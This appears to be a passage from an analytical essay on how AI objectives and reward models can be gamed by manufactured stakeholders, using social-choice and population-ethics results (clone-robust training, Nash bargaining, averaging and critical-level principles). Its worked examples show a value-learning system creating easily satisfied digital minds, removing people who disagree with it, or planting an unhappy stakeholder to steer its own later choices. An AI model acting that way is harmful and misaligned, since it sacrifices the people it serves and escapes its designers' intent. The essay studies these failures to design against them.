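Even mild similarity sharply reduces the effective count. A thousand genuine people with r = 0.1 count as about ten, and so do a million, because n_eff cannot exceed 1/r.

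A manufacturer can avoid the discount by varying traits that don't matter. Suppose a platform measures correlation over 100 yes-or-no questions. The manufacturer cares about one of them, so the fakes all answer that one the same way and toss a coin for the other 99. Their average correlation is about 0.01, and a thousand of them count as 91 people. Eleven of them count as 10.0, enough to outweigh a thousand genuine opponents with an average correlation of 0.1, who count as 9.9. The genuine opponents lose because their opinions are correlated, as real people's opinions are.

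The platform could instead measure similarity only on the question it is deciding. Random answers on other subjects would then no longer make accounts look distinct, but everyone on the same side would be treated as identical. A million people who agreed would together count the same as one opponent, much as they do under the rules in Conitzer's theorem.

Whether the discount makes sense depends on what the votes are for. If people are estimating a fact, those who read the same newspaper may share its mistakes, so a thousand of them provide much less evidence than a thousand independent observers. If people are expressing preferences, agreement doesn't reduce what each of them has at stake. A thousand villagers who depend on one well will all answer questions about it the same way, but each of them still has a water supply to lose.

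### What clone-robust training would mean for people

*Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang, 2025) develops a similarity discount for reward models. The discount corrects the Borda count's sensitivity to near-duplicate answers, so it applies to the answers that annotators compare, not to the annotators. The method represents each answer as a point in a space of possible answers and gives it a weight equal to the share of the space closer to it than to any other answer in the dataset. It then multiplies each comparison's term in the loss by the weights of both answers.

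They illustrate this with answers at three corners of a square, weighted 0.375, 0.25 and 0.375. When they add a fourth answer close to one of the outer two, the original's weight drops from 0.375 to 0.025 and the new answer gets 0.395. The other two weights fall slightly, to 0.34 and 0.24. Procaccia and colleagues prove that the change in the learned rewards can be made arbitrarily small by adding a close enough duplicate, provided that each annotator's reward changes smoothly from one answer to the next.

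They also tried the weights on descriptions of Paris, with a language model playing annotators who wanted to read about food, art or romance. With standard training, romance had the highest average reward, but adding near-duplicate descriptions put art on top. With the weights, adding the near-duplicates hardly changed the rewards. They used only one prompt, chosen to show the problem, and draw no conclusion about how common it is.

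As it stands, the method does not protect against fake annotators, because it has no information about who made each comparison. In the example with 60 annotators for A and 40 for B, adding 40 fake annotators for B would still reverse the result.

One could apply the same weights to people by mapping their opinions or traits. Exact copies would then split one person's weight. The theorem's basic idea would carry over, since near-identical people who vote alike would add almost nothing, but other parts would carry over less well.

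The smoothness assumption is much less plausible for people. Two nearly identical descriptions of Paris are about equally good, but two people with nearly identical profiles can want opposite things. A manufacturer could exploit this by creating a fake stakeholder for each genuine supporter of A, with the same profile but a vote for B. Each fake would take about half of the genuine supporter's weight and give it to B.

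Weighting by territory also favours outliers. Suppose a hundred people have opinions spread evenly from 0 to 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. The person at 0.5 is closest to everything above that point, so they get about half of the weight. If someone adds a fake at 1, it takes over everything above 0.75 and gets a quarter of the weight, as much as about fifty of the people below 0.5 combined. Someone manufacturing stakeholders would therefore give them opinions that nobody holds.

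Halpern and colleagues point out that even for answers, the guarantee depends on the chosen measure of distance and space of possibilities. A poor choice produces a worse reward model. When the rule is applied to people, the choice also determines whose preferences count for less, and those people might reasonably object.

### Bargaining

Nash bargaining, named after the mathematician John Nash, starts from the status quo, which stays in force if the parties fail to agree. It chooses the outcome with the highest product of gains:

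(u₁ − d₁) × (u₂ − d₂) × … × (uₙ − dₙ)

where dᵢ is party i's utility under the status quo. A product favours balanced outcomes. Halpern and colleagues compare an answer that gives everyone a utility of 2 with one that gives half the people 3 and the other half 1. The averages are equal, but for two people the products are 4 and 3, so the balanced answer wins.

A rule that counts groups or distinct views needs more information than ordinary training collects. Halpern and colleagues explain that if each annotator makes only one comparison, the data look the same whether everyone is indifferent or the population is evenly split between strong opposing preferences. Under mild assumptions, two comparisons from each annotator are enough to tell these cases apart, but the developer must record which comparisons came from the same person.

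If a party appears k times, the product includes its gain k times, so k becomes an exponent. Suppose two parties divide a sum of money, and each gets nothing if they disagree. If x is the first party's share, the product x(1 − x) is highest at x = 1/2. If the first party appears twice, the rule maximises x²(1 − x) instead, and that party's share rises to 2/3. With k appearances, its share is k/(k + 1).

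The economist John Harsanyi's joint-bargaining paradox describes the same effect from the other direction. Three people who bargain separately over a sum get a third each. If two of them bargain as one, they get half between them instead of two-thirds. Joining forces ought to strengthen their position, but this rule gives them a reason to split up.

However many parties there are, a party that uses extra identities gets a share of the money equal to its chance of winning under random dictatorship.

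The Polis score is also a product, so it has a version of the same problem. Suppose 90% of group A supports one statement and 60% supports another, while group B's percentages are reversed. Both statements score 0.54. If the software divides B into two groups with the same opinions, A's favourite falls to 0.9 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.32, while B's favourite falls only to 0.6 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.49. A faction that can't pass off its fake participants as a new minority might still gain by using them to split its own group, though the software allows at most five groups in total.

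As long as some outcome benefits everyone, Nash bargaining never picks one that leaves a genuine stakeholder worse off than the status quo. Copies can still take nearly all of the gains from an agreement. An invented party that gains only from outcome X is more effective than a copy, because it reduces the product of gains to zero for every other outcome. X then wins if every genuine party gains even slightly from it. An invented party that gains from nothing can block any change, because no agreement then benefits everyone.

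A party gains nothing by splitting in two if its exponent is divided between the halves. With an exponent of 1/2 for each half, the product is x^(1/2) × x^(1/2) × (1 − x), and the party's share returns to 1/2. But the designer can only divide the exponent after finding out that the two bargainers used to be one.

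## If the system can create stakeholders, does it matter whether it sums or averages?

In the first section, a system that maximised the sum of everyone's utility built 500 easily pleased beings instead of helping the 100 existing people. Maximising the average is an obvious fix, but it helps less than one would hope, even though an average of utilities between 0 and 1 can never exceed 1, while a sum can keep growing with the population.

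Tarsney and Thomas (2020), in *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds*, set out the formulas for three principles. If n people have utilities u₁, u₂, … , uₙ, the scores are:

| Principle | Score |
| --- | --- |
| Total | u₁ + u₂ + … + uₙ |
| Average | (u₁ + u₂ + … + uₙ) / n |
| Critical-level | (u₁ + u₂ + … + uₙ) − cn, for a fixed level c |

### Same people, same ranking

Suppose the same n people exist whichever option the system chooses. If option X has a larger sum than option Y, it also has a larger average, because we divide both sums by the same n. It has a larger critical-level score too, because we subtract the same cn from both. The three principles therefore rank all the options identically. The proof requires only that the number of people is the same under each option, so it also works if the people themselves differ.

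In an earlier example, 60 annotators preferred A, 40 preferred B, and someone registered 40 fakes for B. If everyone values their preferred answer at 1 and the other at 0, A's total is 60 and B's is 80. The averages are 0.43 and 0.57, and the critical-level scores with c = 0.5 are −10 and 10. B wins under all three rules. Averaging doesn't protect against the fakes because they are on the list whether the system chooses A or B. The same is true of real beings that somebody has already created.

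### When creating someone counts as an improvement

Summing and averaging can rank options differently when the system's choice affects how many people there are. Suppose n people have a mean utility of m, so their total utility is nm. The system can create one new being with utility u, but doing so lowers the existing people's total utility by K. The new total is nm − K + u, and the new average is (nm − K + u)/(n + 1).

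- Under the total principle, this is an improvement if nm − K + u > nm, which means u > K.
- Under the average principle, it is an improvement if (nm − K + u)/(n + 1) > m. Multiplying both sides by n + 1 gives nm − K + u > nm + m, which means u > m + K.
- Under the critical-level principle, it is an improvement if nm − K + u − c(n + 1) > nm − cn, which means u > c + K.

If creation is free, the thresholds are 0, m and c. The average principle is in effect a critical-level principle whose level moves with the population's mean. (How high to set a fixed c is a hard question of its own.)

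Under averaging, the threshold for adding a person is the current mean, which can be very low. Blackorby, Bossert and Donaldson (2001), in *The Axiomatic Approach to Population Ethics*, give the example of two people with utilities of 6 and −14, where a utility below zero means a life not worth living. Their mean is −4, so adding a person at −2 counts as an improvement. The worse an averaging system serves its existing people, therefore, the lower the utility at which creating a new person counts as an improvement.

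The total principle has a different weakness, because its results depend on where the scale puts zero. If a designer scores every being from 0, for the worst outcome it could face, to 1, for the best, then no being has a negative utility. Under the total principle, creating beings that get almost nothing they want then counts as an improvement, provided they need few enough resources. Lowering everyone's score by 0.5 would stop this, but that is the same as using a critical level of 0.5.

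### A hundred people and nine hundred easily pleased beings

Suppose utilities run from 0 to 1 and a hundred people average 0.6. The system can build beings whose preferences are trivial to satisfy. *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* suggests a mind that wants there to be at least fourteen stars, or one that wants a particular red button pressed at least once. If its preferences count, such a being has a utility of 1 almost as soon as it exists.

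Each being costs the original people 0.01 in all, or 0.0001 per person. The system builds 900 of them, so each original loses 0.09.

| | Before | After |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average among the originals | 0.6 | 0.51 |
| Total score | 60 | 951 |
| Average score | 0.6 | 0.951 |
| Critical-level score, c = 0.5 | 10 | 451 |

The change counts as an improvement under all three principles, although every original stakeholder is worse off. The first new being needs a utility above 0.01 under the total principle, 0.51 under the critical-level principle and 0.61 under the average principle. Its utility is 1, which exceeds all three thresholds.

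Under averaging, the system stops only when the originals have nothing left to lose, after it has added 6,000 beings. Each satisfied newcomer raises the mean and with it the threshold. After 900 beings, the threshold is 0.961, so a being with a utility of 0.8, which would have passed at the start, no longer does. But a being with a utility of 1 always passes, because the mean climbs towards 0.99 without reaching it, which keeps the threshold below 1.

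Under the total principle, it takes 61 beings with a utility of 1 to justify reducing all hundred originals to zero at once. It takes 121 under the critical-level principle and 151 under the average principle. Averaging makes the sacrifice harder to justify, but 151 is still a small number of copies to make of a program that wants a button pressed.

Tarsney and Thomas derive a general formula for the largest total loss that averaging will impose on the existing people. It is N(f − m), where N is the number of newcomers, f is their mean utility, and m is the mean utility the existing people would otherwise have. This maximum loss grows in proportion to the number of newcomers, just as it does under the total principle. Tarsney and Thomas call this surprising, since people usually assume that numbers don't matter under averaging. It happens because the existing people hardly affect the average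 once the newcomers vastly outnumber them.

### Where averaging helps

Averaging does stop a system from creating large numbers of barely satisfied beings. If the 900 each had a utility of 0.3 instead of 1, the total would still rise from 60 to 321, but the average would fall from 0.6 to 0.321 and the critical-level score from 10 to −179. This safeguard would be valuable if newcomers were hard to please, but a system that designs their preferences has no reason to make them that way.

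Averaging also gives more weight to helping existing people when the alternative is creating new ones. Tarsney and Thomas imagine ten billion people, each with a utility of 1. The system can raise them all to 2, or create any number of new people at 1.5. The total principle favours creation if the number of new people is large enough, while the average principle always favours helping existing people.

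In the example of the hundred people, suppose the system could instead raise them all to 0.96. An averaging system would do that, because 0.96 is higher than 0.951, while a totalling system would build the beings, because 951 is higher than 96. But people's preferences conflict and take many resources to satisfy. If the system can raise people only to 0.9, an averaging system would build the beings too. Averaging is a safeguard only when the system can satisfy people almost as fully as it can satisfy minds designed to be easily satisfied.

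### Removing people who are below average

Removing someone below the average raises it, just as adding someone above it does. Suppose fifty of the hundred people have a utility of 0.8 and the other fifty have 0.4. If the system painlessly removes the second group and nobody else is affected, the average rises from 0.6 to 0.8. The critical-level score rises from 10 to 15, because each person at 0.4 was contributing −0.1. The total falls from 60 to 40, so here the total principle is the safest of the three.

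*Average Utilitarianisms* (Hurka, 1982) shows that maximising average happiness from now on can require us to kill someone who is very happy. In Hurka's example, almost everyone enjoys 1,000 units of happiness a year, on a scale where no one today gets more than 10. The principle requires us to kill the one person who has only 900.

In a value-learning system, a person has low utility when the system has done little of what they want. The system could therefore gain by removing the people who disagree with what it is doing.

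Creating satisfied beings makes the problem worse. After the system builds the 900 beings, the originals are at 0.51 and the population average is 0.951, so removing all the originals would raise the average to 1. Under the critical-level principle, each original still adds 0.01 to the score. But once the system has built more than 1,000 beings, the originals fall below 0.5, and removing them raises the critical-level score too.

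### Counting everyone who ever lives

The usual reply is that these calculations count only the people alive at a given moment. Blackorby and colleagues instead compare complete histories of the world, using each person's utility over a whole life. Killing someone then shortens their life, but that person is still counted.

Suppose a hundred people have an average lifetime utility of 0.6. One of them will reach 0.4 if she lives on, but only 0.2 if she dies now. Her death would raise the average over the survivors from 0.6 to 0.602, but lower the average over everyone who ever lives to 0.598.

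This works only if lifetime utility is a sum over the life, as in the version of averaging that Hurka says escapes the objection. If the system instead averaged over the moments of each life, someone who spent the first half at 0.9 and the second at 0.5 would score 0.7 if they lived the whole life but 0.9 if they died halfway through.

Timeless counting doesn't make creating stakeholders any harder to justify, since the thresholds are the same for lifetime utilities as for momentary ones. It also doesn't rule out killing people to make room for others. Suppose killing someone halfway through a life worth 0.6 reduces their lifetime utility by 0.3 and frees enough resources for a new being. With K at 0.3, the newcomer needs a utility above 0.3 under the total principle, 0.8 under the critical-level principle and 0.9 under the average principle, and a being that wants a button pressed exceeds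 all three thresholds.

*Sharing the World with Digital Minds* predicts that economic pressure could lead to digital minds being frequently erased and replaced by newer ones. This kind of turnover could let a system create stakeholders with less hardware if lifetime utility measures only how fully a being's preferences were met. The system could run a mind for one second, press the button it wants pressed, delete the mind and start the next on the same hardware. Each would count as a complete and perfectly satisfied life. A designer could prevent this by making utility build up over time, but the system could then gain by keeping such minds running for longer.

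### How the dead and the distant affect the average

If everyone who ever lives counts towards the average, then how well dead people lived can affect what we should do now. Blackorby and colleagues adapt an example of Parfit's in which a parent can spend resources on a disabled child or have a second child. Helping the first child gives the parent a utility of 6 and the child 5. Having a second child gives the parent 6, the first child 0 and the second child 6. Suppose the only other person who ever lives is Euclid. If his life was worth 4, the average is 5 if the parent helps the first child and 4 if the parent has a second, so the parent should help the first. If his life was worth −10, the averages are 1/3 and 1/2, so the parent should have the second. The total principle favours having the second child, which many people find wrong, but its verdict does not depend on how well Euclid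 lived.

The dead could matter a great deal in practice. About a hundred billion humans have ever lived, and Tarsney and Thomas estimate, on cautious assumptions, that nearly 10¹⁸ mammals have lived since the dinosaurs went extinct. Most of these mammals had short lives, perhaps with lifetime utility close to zero. If they count, the mean is also close to zero, and almost any life with positive utility is above it.

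Tarsney and Thomas prove that when a large enough population exists regardless of the decision, the average principle agrees with a critical-level principle whose level is that population's mean. If that mean is near zero, averaging is almost the same as totalling. So the change that stops averaging from rewarding killing may also stop it from penalizing the creation of barely satisfied beings.

Someone could bring this about deliberately. Tarsney and Thomas imagine that everyone in our galaxy maximises the average, while the inhabitants of Andromeda want us to maximise the total. The Andromedans breed enormous numbers of tiny animals with bland lives and send us proof. Our average drops to nearly zero, and we start behaving as they wish. In the example of the hundred people, adding 9,900 beings with a utility of 0 would lower the mean from 0.6 to 0.006. Creating beings with a utility of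 0.3 would then raise the mean instead of lowering it, so the system would favour creating them. The manufactured stakeholders don't have to vote or want anything in particular. Tarsney and Thomas think real opportunities for this may be limited, because if the universe already contains a vast population, a few more beings will hardly change its mean.

A designer could tell the system to ignore the past and average only over the people its choices might still affect, but this would bring back both Hurka's objection and the opportunity for manipulation. In another of Tarsney and Thomas's examples, an agent must choose between creating three people at 5 and one person at 6. It would choose the one person, for an average of 6. But an earlier agent, which follows the same principle and wants the three people, arranges for someone with a utility of −1 to be alive at that time. The average is now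 3.5 with the three people and 2.5 with the one, so the later agent creates the three. A system that recalculated its average every year could likewise manufacture an unhappy stakeholder to influence its own later choices.

Another proposal, *Sum of Averages*, averages lifetime well-being among people whose lives start at about the same time, then adds up the averages. Euclid's well-being no longer affects the choice, but a system could exploit the boundaries between periods by starting each of the 900 beings in a period when nobody else is born. Each would then add 1 to the score, as under the total principle.

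### Counting only those who exist either way

A designer could keep the sum or average but change who is counted, so that the system scores each option only by its effects on people who will exist whatever it chooses. In the example, only the original hundred would count. Building the 900 beings would lower the original hundred's average from 0.6 to 0.51, so the system would not build them.

This is a simple version of what philosophers call a person-affecting view. *Population Ethics* quotes Jan Narveson's slogan for it: "We are in favor of making people happy, but neutral about making happy people". Blackorby, Bossert and Donaldson (2005), in *Population Ethics and the Value of Life*, give one reason to find it attractive, although they do not adopt it. People who don't exist have no interests, so nobody gains by being brought into existence. On that reasoning, creating a being with a utility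 of 1 is not a gain of 1 for anyone.

The main difficulty is that large decisions change which people are born. A new energy policy alters where people work, whom they meet and when they have children, so after a century or so the population may consist of entirely different people. Parfit called this the non-identity problem. Suppose one policy leads to people with wonderful lives, and another leads to different people whose lives are much worse but still worth living. Nobody in either group exists under both policies, so a system that counts only people who exist either way treats the policies as equally good. *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* points out that a strict version of the view gives us no reason to limit climate change for the sake of future generations.

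The view therefore protects people alive today, but not their descendants, from manufactured beings. Suppose a plan to build the beings does humans no harm for fifty years and then leaves them much worse off. If the plan also changes which humans are born, the losses to those humans do not count against it.

Blackorby and colleagues avoid the non-identity problem by requiring anonymity, meaning that a population is judged by its utilities regardless of who has them. Under an anonymous principle, the policy with the wonderful lives is clearly better. But anonymity also rules out treating newcomers differently for being new. A designer who wants the system to care about future generations without rewarding it for creating beings needs some other way to distinguish future generations from the beings the system creates.

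A system that ignores everyone it creates would also ignore their suffering. Many people with person-affecting views therefore accept an asymmetry, under which creating a miserable being is bad but creating a happy one is not good. *Population Ethics* objects that this favours an empty world over one where nearly everyone has an excellent life and a few people have a terrible disease. This is a serious objection to the asymmetry as a theory of whether humans should have children, but a bias towards creating too few minds seems much less worrying in a rule for when an AI system may mass-produce them.

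### Efficiency when the population can change

Economists have faced the same choice about whom to count. An outcome is efficient if nobody can gain without someone else losing, so checking for efficiency requires comparing each person's position in that outcome with their position in every alternative. This is a problem when some people exist in only one of the outcomes being compared. *Efficiency with Endogenous Population Growth* (Golosov, Jones and Tertilt, 2007) proposes two ways to extend the definition to such cases.

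P-efficiency covers everyone who might exist and assigns a utility to being unborn. A-efficiency compares any two outcomes only for the people alive in both. In an example from an earlier version of the paper, either one person consumes one unit of goods or two people consume half a unit each. Only the one-person outcome is A-efficient, because the person alive in both outcomes gets more in that one. Both outcomes are P-efficient if being unborn has a utility of zero, because moving to the one-person outcome would take half a unit from the second person.

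The two standards also disagree about the 900 beings, assuming that being unborn has a utility below 1:

| | Creation makes the originals worse off | Creation costs nobody anything |
| --- | --- | --- |
| P-efficient | Creating and not creating | Only creating |
| A-efficient | Only not creating | Creating and not creating |

Golosov and colleagues prove that if everyone alive is better off than the unborn, and the unborn are indifferent to what the living consume, then no outcome that leaves out any of the living can be better by the P standard. P-efficiency can therefore never show that a system has created too many contented beings. It is also closely linked to the critical-level principle, because giving every unborn person a utility of c and adding up the utilities of everyone who might exist produces the same ranking as a critical-level principle with that c.

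A-efficiency is closer to what a designer worried about manufactured stakeholders would want, because it gives existing people more control over the creation of new people. In one of Golosov and colleagues' examples, the only A-efficient number of children is the number the parent most wants, while a range of numbers is P-efficient.

But A-efficiency can go in circles. Suppose the originals are equally well off under three options, each of which creates two of three possible beings:

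| | Ivy | Jon | Kit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Option 1 | 0.8 | 0.4 | not created |
| Option 2 | not created | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Option 3 | 0.4 | not created | 0.8 |

Jon is the only newcomer in both options 1 and 2, and he is better off in 2. Kit is better off in 3 than in 2, and Ivy is better off in 1 than in 3. Each option loses to another, so none is A-efficient. This can happen only if the originals have no unique favourite. If they had one, every alternative would make at least one of them worse off, so the favourite would be A-efficient. Golosov and colleagues show in a supplement that cases with no A-efficient outcome are exceptional.

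Summing can follow even if we don't compare existence with non-existence. *Expectational Total Utilitarianism Is Implied by Social and Individual Dominance* (2023) starts from a principle that judges risky options by their effects on people who are sure to exist. Together with a dominance condition for society as a whole, this principle implies that we should maximise expected total welfare.

### Once the beings exist

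Person-affecting views and A-efficiency give the original stakeholders priority only while the new beings' existence is still undecided. *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* observes that the complications no longer apply once the beings exist. They then exist whatever the system chooses next, so it counts them in full.

A system that evaluates one decision at a time could therefore reach the outcome it was supposed to avoid. Suppose it can create the 900 beings, with a utility of 0.9 each, without making anyone worse off. The originals stay at 0.6, so a person-affecting system is indifferent, and even a tiny benefit to the originals would be enough for it to create the beings. It then considers a transfer that lowers each original by 0.09 and raises each new being by 0.1. The originals lose 9 in total and the beings gain 90. Since all 1,000 now exist either way, the transfer is an improvement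 under the total, average and critical-level principles, and a system that applies any of them to those who exist either way will make it. The originals end up at 0.51 and the beings at 1, as before.

If the system evaluated both steps as a single plan, it would not create the beings, because the originals would lose. This works only if the system correctly predicts its own later decisions. Planning this way also doesn't help when somebody else creates the beings, because the system's first decision is then whether to make the transfer.

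## Can a critical level remove the incentive to create stakeholders?

A critical level can remove the incentive to create stakeholders only if it is at least as high as the best utility any being could have. Every ordinary birth then counts as neutral or as a loss. The level of 0.5 in the previous section's examples was too low, because a being designed to have a utility of 1 exceeds it. Raising the level makes creation less rewarding, but it also makes the principle's other implications harder to accept.

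### Why economists want a fixed level

Blackorby and colleagues derive critical-level principles from conditions on how to rank populations. Four of the conditions are fairly modest:

- If the same people exist in two outcomes, and one outcome is better for someone and worse for nobody, it is better overall.
- When the population stays the same, small changes in utility never make the ranking jump.
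- The ranking satisfies anonymity, so it makes no difference which person has which utility.
- For every population, there is some utility at which adding one more person makes things neither better nor worse.

The fifth condition, existence independence, is the most important. It requires that a decision not depend on the number or well-being of people it doesn't affect. Blackorby and colleagues imagine a small group that leaves Earth, settles near a distant star and loses contact. When the colonists face a big decision, they shouldn't need to find out whether anyone still lives on Earth, but the average principle would require them to.

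This condition forces the critical level to be the same for every population. Suppose that adding Ann to some population is neutral if her utility is 0.5. Her arrival doesn't affect the others, so who they are and how many exist can't change this, and 0.5 must be neutral for every other population too. Blackorby and colleagues proved that the only rules meeting all five conditions subtract a fixed c from each person's utility and add up the results, possibly after adjusting the utilities to give more weight to the worse off.

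The conditions allow c to be zero, which gives the total principle. The main reason to set c higher is to avoid what Parfit called the Repugnant Conclusion. Under the total principle, for any population of very happy people, there is a better population of many more people whose lives are barely worth living. In an example from Sakamoto (2024), *How to Avoid Both the Repugnant and Sadistic Conclusions*, ten people with a well-being of 10 add up to 100, while 101 people with a well-being of 1 add up to 101. If c is 2, the scores are 80 and −101, so the smaller population is better.

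In Parfit's example of a parent who can either help a first child or have a second, the total principle favours having the second. Any critical level c above 1 favours helping the first child instead, however well Euclid's life went.

### How high would the level have to be?

In the previous section's example, a system could build 900 beings with a utility of 1 each, and each being would lower the total utility of the hundred original people by 0.01. Building them all changes the critical-level score by 900 × (1 − c) − 9. The table compares this with the effect of one ordinary birth, assuming the child has a utility of 0.6 and nobody else is affected.

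| c | Building the 900 beings | One ordinary birth |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | +891 | +0.6 |
| 0.5 | +441 | +0.1 |
| 0.9 | +81 | −0.3 |
| 0.99 | 0 | −0.39 |
| 1 | −9 | −0.4 |

A critical level of 0.99 is enough here only because creating each being takes some resources. The fewer resources each being takes, the closer c has to be to 1, and if beings take none, the system stops gaining from creating them only when c reaches 1. If utility had no upper bound, no level would be high enough, because someone could always design a being whose utility exceeds it.

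At c = 1, no birth can raise the score by itself. Preventing the birth of a child who would have had a utility of 0.6 raises the score by 0.4, so the system would lower existing people's total utility by up to 0.4 to prevent it. The parents' wish for a child counts against preventing the birth, but only by as much as having the child would raise their own utility. A system with influence over housing or medicine could therefore often raise the score by discouraging people from having children. Each future generation of a hundred people at 0.6 would lower the score by 40, so unless those people benefited others enough to make up for it, the score would be higher if the present generation were the last.

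A designer could apply c = 1 to artificial beings and a lower level to human children. But this would violate anonymity.

### Large populations near the level

A positive critical level c blocks the original Repugnant Conclusion but allows a version of it at a higher level of utility. If c is 0.5, a hundred people with a utility of 1 score 50. People with a utility of 0.51 add 0.01 each, so 5,001 of them score 50.01. A system could therefore replace any population, however happy, with a large enough one whose members are just above c.

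Sakamoto calls this the weak repugnant conclusion and notes that it is less troubling when c is high, because people just above a high level have good lives. But with a high c, the system can rank one person above a billion people who are almost as well off. If c is 0.9, one person with a utility of 0.9 scores 0, while a billion people, each with a utility of 0.89, score −10 million.

### When creating suffering scores better

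Arrhenius (2000), in *An Impossibility Theorem for Welfarist Axiologies*, describes another problem, which he calls the Sadistic Conclusion, that adding people with negative welfare can be better than adding people with positive welfare. To see how it arises, let zero stand for a life that is neither good nor bad for the person living it, and allow utilities below zero.

With the critical level c at 0.5, adding 100 people with a utility of 0.4 changes the score by 100 × (0.4 − 0.5) = −10. Adding one person with a utility of −5, a life of terrible suffering, changes it by −5.5. If those were the only options, the system would create the person who suffers. Raising c makes this worse. At c = 1, adding 100 people with a utility of 0.9 also changes the score by −10, while adding the suffering person changes it by −6.

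The average principle has the same fault. In Sakamoto's example, ten people each have a well-being of 10. Adding a hundred people at 1 lowers the average to 1.8, but adding one person at −1 lowers it only to 9.

Blackorby and colleagues accept the Sadistic Conclusion to keep independence. They argue that the principle already implies that adding people below c is bad, so it is unsurprising that adding enough of them is worse than adding one person in misery. They also argue that the problem needn't concern us if some available option gives the people who ever live an average utility above c, because the principle will then choose such an option. This is a reasonable defence of a modest c. It fails at the level needed to remove the incentive to create beings. If utilities are capped at 1, that level is 1, and no average can exceed it.

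A stronger version of the conclusion is that for any population of people with negative welfare, there is a worse population in which everyone has positive welfare. *Critical-Level Population Principles and the Repugnant Conclusion* (Blackorby, Bossert and Donaldson, 2002) shows that no critical-level principle avoids both this stronger version and the Repugnant Conclusion.

In their earlier paper, Blackorby and colleagues describe a restricted principle that does avoid both. It uses the critical-level score when average utility is above c, the average when it is between 0 and c, and the total when it is zero or below. Any outcome in a higher range ranks above any outcome in a lower one. But if c is 1, no average is above c, so the restricted principle ranks all outcomes with a positive average exactly as the average principle does. A system following it would therefore build the 900 beings.

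The restricted principle also violates independence, because its ranking of the parent's options can depend on Euclid's utility. With c = 2, if Euclid's utility was 10, helping the first child ranks higher, with a value of 15 against 14. If his utility was −14, having the second child ranks higher, with a value of −3 against −4.

### Can any objective avoid these conclusions?

Arrhenius proved that the trouble is not specific to critical levels. If a ranking of populations depends only on people's welfare and satisfies three reasonable conditions, it implies at least one of three counterintuitive conclusions. Eckersley (2019), in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, applies this result to the objectives of AI systems. He restates it as a list of six conclusions, at least one of which every complete ranking must accept:

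- The Repugnant Conclusion.
- The Sadistic Conclusion.
- For any equal population, there is a better one of the same size with more inequality and a lower total.
- One population can be better than another of the same size even though everyone in it is worse off.
- Adding a group can be bad even though adding a larger and worse-off group would be good.
- No number of excellent new lives can make up for one person's falling from slightly above zero to slightly below it.

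The total principle accepts the Repugnant Conclusion, and a critical-level principle with a positive c accepts the Sadistic Conclusion.

Eckersley also presents a simpler theorem of Arrhenius's, whose proof takes only a few steps. With illustrative numbers, it goes like this:

1. Start with 100 people at 0.9.
2. Raise them to 0.91 and add 9,900 people at 0.01. The original people gain and the newcomers' lives are worth living, so this seems no worse.
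3. Give all 10,000 people 0.02 instead. The total rises from 190 to 200 and the inequality disappears, so this seems at least as good.
4. Raise everyone to 0.03, which is clearly better.

It follows that a population of 10,000 people at 0.03 is better than one of 100 people at 0.9, yet many people would say the opposite. A critical-level principle with c = 0.5 avoids this result because step 2 fails under it: each newcomer lowers the score by 0.49.

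Eckersley argues that learning from people's judgments instead of following a formula doesn't avoid the problem if the system ends up with a complete ranking, because the people who supervise it will make the same conflicting judgments. A reward model gives each outcome a single score, so it has to contradict at least one of those judgments.

Suppose equal numbers of annotators judge each step above, and the same number compare the last population with the first. All of them approve of every step but prefer the first population to the last. A Bradley–Terry model fitted to these comparisons gives the four populations equal scores. One extra vote for the last population over the first ranks each population above the one before it, with the 10,000 people at 0.03 on top. When genuine stakeholders' judgments conflict in this way, a single manufactured annotator can decide which of those judgments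 the ranking contradicts.

### Leaving some comparisons undecided

Eckersley proposes that AI systems making high-stakes decisions should not have complete rankings. A system could treat some outcomes as impossible to compare, or assign a probability to one being better than another. Either approach reduces the conflict but doesn't remove it. A system that leaves comparisons undecided must do so for at least two of the conflicting judgments. If it uses probabilities and the conflict has n steps, at least one judgment must have a probability of at least 1/n of being violated, which is 25% for the four judgments above.

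Eckersley mentions a theory by the philosopher John Broome in which the neutral level is vague. Suppose a system treats every c from 0 to 1 as acceptable and acts only if the change is an improvement at all of them. Building the 900 beings changes the score by anything from +891 to −9, so the system doesn't build them. An ordinary birth changes it by anything from +0.6 to −0.4, so the system has no reason to prevent one either, which makes this approach better than fixing c at 1.

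But the system would also reject many good plans that affect how many people are born. Suppose a hospital reform would raise the hundred people's total utility by 9 and lead to 20 more people being born with a utility of 0.5 each. The change in score ranges from +19 at c = 0 to −1 at c = 1, so the system would reject the reform. It could ask a human or choose at random in such cases, but choosing at random would sometimes mean building the 900 beings, and Eckersley admits that none of the available options is ideal.

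### What it takes to avoid both conclusions

Sakamoto shows that a complete ranking can avoid both the Repugnant and the Sadistic Conclusion and still satisfy several standard conditions, including continuity. It has to give up a condition that Sakamoto regards as non-standard, which is roughly that large enough gains for everyone else can make up for adding one person with zero well-being to a happy population.

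Sakamoto's example of such a ranking adds two terms. One grows with total well-being but never exceeds a fixed limit. The other is similar to a geometric mean, the nth root of everyone's well-being multiplied together, and it drops to zero if anyone's well-being is zero or below. Suppose the first term is T/(1 + T), where T is the total. A hundred people with well-being of 0.9 score 0.99 + 0.9 = 1.89. If one person at zero joins them, the score falls to 0.99, and no gains for the others can raise it above 1. Sakamoto considers this unacceptable, since one such person could ruin a "galactic utopia" with trillions of happy people.

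This ranking would also be easy to manipulate. Someone could create a being with zero well-being that will exist whatever the system does. The second term is then zero for every option, so the system ranks options by their totals, as the total principle does. Even without such a being, the ranking would favour building the 900 beings. If the originals are all equally well off, building the 900 raises the geometric mean from 0.6 to 0.93 and the total from 60 to 951.

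Another of Sakamoto's rankings keeps the condition about zero well-being and gives up continuity. It compares the amount of negative well-being first and uses positive well-being only to break ties. One slightly bad life then outweighs any number of excellent ones, which Sakamoto also finds unacceptable.

Under Sakamoto's broader definition of the Sadistic Conclusion, a ranking is sadistic if it ranks one group above another but sometimes favors adding the worse group to an existing population. A critical-level principle is never sadistic in this sense, because it gives a group the same score whoever else exists. Sakamoto proves that avoiding a strict version of this sadism is equivalent to a form of independence. But any complete ranking that avoids it, treats people fairly and has a critical level for at least one population leads to the weak repugnant conclusion. The choice is therefore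 between accepting large populations just above the critical level and letting people influence decisions that don't affect them.

### When manufactured beings are the background

Independence has a practical advantage where stakeholders can be manufactured. As the previous section explained, an averaging system's critical level approaches the mean of what Tarsney and Thomas call the background population, everyone who will exist whatever the system chooses. Someone who creates enough beings can therefore set that level.

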